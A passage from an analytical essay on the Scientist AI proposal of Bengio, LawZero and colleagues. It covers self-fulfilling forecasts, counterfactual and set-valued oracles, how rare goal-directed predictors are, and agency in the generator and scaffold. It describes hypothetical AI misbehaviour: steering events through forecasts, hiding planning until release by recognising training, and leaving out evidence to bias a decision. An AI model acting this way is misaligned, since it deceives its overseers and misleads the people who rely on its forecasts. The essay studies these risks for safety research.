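Bengio and colleagues also state the rule mathematically. If two possible futures are equally probable under the prior and fit the past equally well, swapping them should not change how training proceeds. To illustrate the steering this is meant to prevent, they use a marker that moves one step left or right along a line each round. If the predictor announces a chance of moving right between 25 and 75 percent, that becomes the actual chance. A predictor with the goal of getting the marker to position 3 would announce 75 percent whenever the marker was further left, including at 2 and at −2. But left and right are mirror images here, so a predictor that respects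 the symmetry and announces 75 percent at 2 must announce 25 percent at −2, which means it can't steer the marker towards 3 from both positions.

However, it could pull the marker towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. The protection also covers only interchangeable futures, and a bank's survival and failure are not interchangeable. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They require the training process to be symmetric, but not the trained system, which will almost certainly make lopsided errors. They leave the exact relation between the mathematical condition and the practical rule to later work.

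### Forecasts that nobody makes

Training on past records removes the reward for causing a bank run, but the estimator must still answer when someone asks about the bank. Its answer may be wrong if it doesn't account for the effect of giving that answer, and if it does, there are two correct answers it could give.

Fornasiere and colleagues draw on work by Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke about oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. With a counterfactual oracle, a machine erases some answers before anyone can read them, and developers grade only those. The oracle learns to forecast what would happen if nobody saw its answer, so it forecasts a 5 percent chance of failure for this bank.

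In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) objects that this answers the wrong question, because anyone who reads the answer knows that it wasn't erased. For example, a weaker bank might have a 30 percent chance of failing without a forecast. That figure is correct only if nobody reads it. If the oracle's owner publishes it, depositors panic and the chance rises to 99 percent.

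Fornasiere and colleagues therefore propose a different set of counterfactual questions, one for each forecast the system might give. What would the chance of failure be if the answer were 5 percent? What if it were 50 percent? The estimator in effect fills in the middle column of the table, and each entry has one correct value. A forecast q is consistent if

q = Q(failure | do(announce q))

Here Q is the estimator's probability, and "do" means that something outside the estimator sets the announcement. The announcement can therefore change what the estimator expects depositors to do, but not its beliefs about the bank's past. Without the "do", the estimator might treat a forecast of 99 percent as evidence that the bank was already insolvent, since a good forecaster wouldn't announce 99 percent for a sound bank.

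The system no longer picks a forecast, so it can't gain anything by picking one. But Fornasiere and colleagues say that evaluating these counterfactuals accurately is an open problem. Only one forecast is issued each time, so nobody finds out what the others would have caused. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating toy situations in which forecasts affect events and adding the results to the data. That could teach the system what the questions mean, but probably not how frightened depositors behave.

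### Choosing between two true forecasts

Something still has to choose between 5 and 99 percent. Bengio and colleagues assign this choice to a scaffold, ordinary program code that people can inspect, and require it to follow explicit rules. One rule might be to select the forecast that the estimator predicts will do less harm, which here is 5 percent. That rule is a goal about the world, but people have chosen it and written it down.

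A rule for choosing forecasts can ignore consequences and still cause serious harm. Fornasiere and colleagues mention one such rule, which picks the forecast that "commits the least about the future". If this means the forecast nearest to 50 percent, the rule also picks 5 percent over 99. But suppose a stronger bank fails 1 percent of the time when depositors are calm and 90 percent of the time when they panic. The same rule would then announce 90 percent and cause a run.

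Heitzig would have the oracle report a set of probabilities, following a rule that leaves it nothing to choose. The oracle must report the smallest set that contains exactly the probabilities that could result from readers acting on any part of it, including no part at all. For the first bank, the chance of failure is 5 percent if the oracle is silent and 5 percent if it announces 5 percent, so it reports only 5 percent. For the weaker bank, the chance is 30 percent if the oracle is silent and 99 percent if it announces either 30 or 99 percent, so it reports both 30 and 99 percent.

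Heitzig aims to remove the oracle's choice but not its influence, which can be considerable. In one of Heitzig's examples, a founder asks how likely her company is to succeed. Forecasts of 10, 80 and 90 percent would each be self-fulfilling, and without a forecast the chance is 40 percent. The smallest set contains 10 percent but neither 80 nor 90, because the chance drifts down from 40 percent towards 10. A founder who reads this might give up on a company that could have succeeded. A variant of the rule includes every self-fulfilling forecast and gives her the range from 10 to 90 percent, which is fairer but hardly helps her. The designers still have to choose between the two rules.

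### The rarity of goal-directed predictors

Even if training never rewards a goal, the system might acquire one by accident. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that an estimator with random initial settings has no coherent goals, and that the ideal posterior it is trained towards has none either. A limited estimator will always remain somewhere between the two, where it could acquire goals.

Bengio argues that dangerous predictors are too rare for training to find one by chance. He compares this to winning a game of Go by moving at random. If only 1 move in 100 is good enough at each turn and the game takes 100 moves, the probability of winning is 0.01^100, or 10^−200. Specifying such a rare way of playing takes about 664 bits, which Bengio proposes as a measure of agency. A predictor that manipulated people towards some difficult end would need a long series of well-chosen forecasts, so he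 expects it to be similarly rare.

The arithmetic is correct, but training doesn't sample every predictor with equal probability. If it did, it would never find an accurate one. A predictor that guessed at random would have about a 10^−301 chance of answering 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly, yet developers routinely train systems to do comparable things. AlphaGo's training found winning strategies in Go, despite the odds Bengio describes, because its rewards steered it towards them.

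Counting moves also exaggerates how much information a goal requires. A single program that searches for good moves might be only 100,000 bits long and can win all 1,000 games, which Bengio counts as taking about 664,000 bits. Under Solomonoff's prior, which halves the probability for each extra bit, that program is far more probable than the count of moves suggests. A neural network starts from random connections, not a random program, so program length may not describe its training either. But the example shows that an ability to pursue goals can be much simpler than a list of everything it leads a system to do.

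Bengio and colleagues allow for the difference between counting and training by splitting the risk into two factors:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of performance on the training objective, among randomly initialised predictors. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is 10^−200 and training multiplies it by a million, the risk is at most 10^−194. If training can multiply it by 10^199, the bound rises to 10 percent. The proof takes a few lines once C has a limit, so the argument depends almost entirely on whether C is small. They argue that it is, because training without information about consequences doesn't favour harmful predictors in the way that AlphaGo's rewards favoured winning. The rarity of dangerous predictors therefore supports their case only when combined with consequence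 invariance.

R may also be larger than it looks. Bengio and colleagues imagine an estimator that checks the replies of a mental health chatbot. To let the chatbot seriously harm 100 users, the estimator might have to misjudge 100 critical replies to each of them. If 1 percent of predictors make each error and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10^−20,000. They use this figure only to give a sense of scale, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. But one false belief, for example that constant flattery does no harm, could cause most of those errors. If one predictor in a million had that belief, the share making those errors would be about 10^−6. Bengio and colleagues accept that such a systematic error can be dangerous, but expect it to be uncommon because it would conflict with much else the system has learned.

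Their appendix gives a more careful estimate for an idealised case. Suppose a predictor answers a million questions, 10,000 of which matter for some harm, and all patterns of error with the same total size are equally likely. On average, 1 percent of the total squared error falls on those 10,000 questions, and the chance that 10 percent or more does is below 10^−31,000. Real networks are less even than this idealised case. Developers can often change a network in some directions with almost no effect on its training score, and Bengio and colleagues warn that harmful errors would be much more common if they lay in those directions.

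Nobody can calculate C or R for a real system. Bengio and colleagues propose training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar scores. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare, but the claim could still be false if the search found none. Their paper is theoretical and leaves such tests to later work. Fornasiere and colleagues report that LawZero is evaluating each component at increasing scales. LawZero (2026) announced in July that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the main components.

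### Whether accuracy favours goals

Critics think training may well favour goals, because goal-directed reasoning helps with hard predictions. Training improves how a predictor chooses what to think about. A general habit of looking for whatever would improve the forecast might replace thousands of special tricks, and it would also work on unfamiliar problems. Once the predictor knew enough about the world, the same habit might lead it to seek more computers or easier questions, as Bostrom feared.

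A defender can reply that influencing the world does not improve the score of a system graded against fixed records. Suppose a half-formed planner tries to frighten its readers by reporting 75 percent when it believes 60. Its expected logarithmic score falls from −0.67 to −0.73, and training weakens whatever caused the change. The estimator also has no memory of earlier questions, so it would have to work out any long plan again for each question or store it in its parameters.

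But a planner that could recognise training might give honest forecasts until its release, leaving training with nothing to correct. This is plausible. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by several LawZero researchers, which found that language models can recognise certain disturbances to their internal activity, including dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. They think models may therefore be able to detect when they are in training.

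The same reasoning applies to any behaviour that appears only after release. A predictor that crashed on its first day in use would also have had a perfect record in training, but nobody expects predictors to do this. The critics need a reason to expect planning in particular, and their best one is that planning, unlike crashing, is useful during training. That makes a predictor likely to develop goals about its own thinking. Extending those goals to computers and people is a further step, which training on fixed records neither rewards nor reliably prevents.

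### Agency in the generator and the scaffold

Goals may be more likely to return in the generator, because it chooses thoughts. An estimator can reject a false argument, but a generator can also make the answer misleading by selecting which true considerations to include. Suppose someone asks whether a bridge will fail this year, and the estimator's probabilities are good but not perfectly consistent. If the generator selects corrosion, the estimator gives corroded bolts a probability of 0.2, and bridge failure 0.5 with them and 0.01 without, so the answer is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 10.8 percent. If the generator instead selects the last inspection, the estimator gives a pass a probability of 0.9, and bridge failure 0.02 after a pass and 0.2 otherwise, so the answer is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 3.8 percent.

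With a perfect posterior, both routes would give the same risk estimate, but this estimator's result depends on which question the generator asks. If the authorities close any bridge with a risk above 5 percent, the choice of question determines whether this bridge closes. A generator with the goal of keeping it open could do so by never mentioning corrosion.

Bengio and colleagues reply that training penalises inconsistent probabilities, so the two answers should move closer together as the estimator improves. They add that the system can average over several lines of reasoning, and that the generator has to express its hypotheses in ordinary language, so a person can read them and look for what is missing. They concede that the system might represent beliefs it can't put into words, so its explanations may be incomplete.

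The scaffold is agentic by design. *AI Safety* (2026) describes one that receives a goal, develops a plan and proposes actions, such as installing a software patch, while the estimator forecasts what each action would do. It recommends adding independent checks rather than relying on the estimator alone. Bengio and colleagues accept that a system built this way may be an agent even if its estimator isn't, and their safety theorem doesn't cover such systems.

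The scaffold also decides which answers to release. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The estimator puts the probability at 55 percent, then estimates a 30 percent chance that releasing this figure would lead to serious harm. The scaffold compares that risk with the risk of not answering and withholds the answer.

Withholding a forecast can also have effects. If depositors know that the scaffold withholds only harmful forecasts, they may withdraw their money when it returns "no prediction" about their bank. The estimator might predict this reaction, but the safety argument depends on withholding being the cautious option. Bengio and colleagues say that cases where it isn't need a separate analysis.

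### Learning without feedback

The Scientist AI also runs no experiments. Suppose two theories fit all the evidence equally well, but a new treatment has a 90 percent chance of working under one and a 10 percent chance under the other. The system forecasts 50 percent and, according to Fornasiere and colleagues, has no drive to settle the question by intervening in the world. Bengio describes it as a theoretical scientist rather than an experimental one, though people could use its forecasts to plan their own experiments.

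A system that never learns from its mistakes will go out of date. A forecaster trained before a new kind of payment app appears may badly misjudge how quickly depositors can withdraw their money. LawZero would add later events to the records and train again. If a bank failed after a forecast of 99 percent, the next system would learn about both the forecast and the failure, but neither system would receive a reward for the failure. This keeps the knowledge fairly current, though with some delay, and the scaffold can look up recent facts in the meantime.

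Retraining still leaves a slower kind of feedback, because people choose which forecasters to trust. Suppose two companies sell forecasts about banks like the first one, and both use estimators that follow LawZero's rule. One company's scaffold always picks the calm forecast, and the other's always picks the alarming one. Both companies' forecasts come true, but the first company's average score is −0.20 and the second's is −0.06. Customers who compare only these records will prefer the second company, whose forecasts cause bank runs. Under consequence invariance, a developer may not choose between versions of an estimator in this way, but that restriction doesn't apply to customers.
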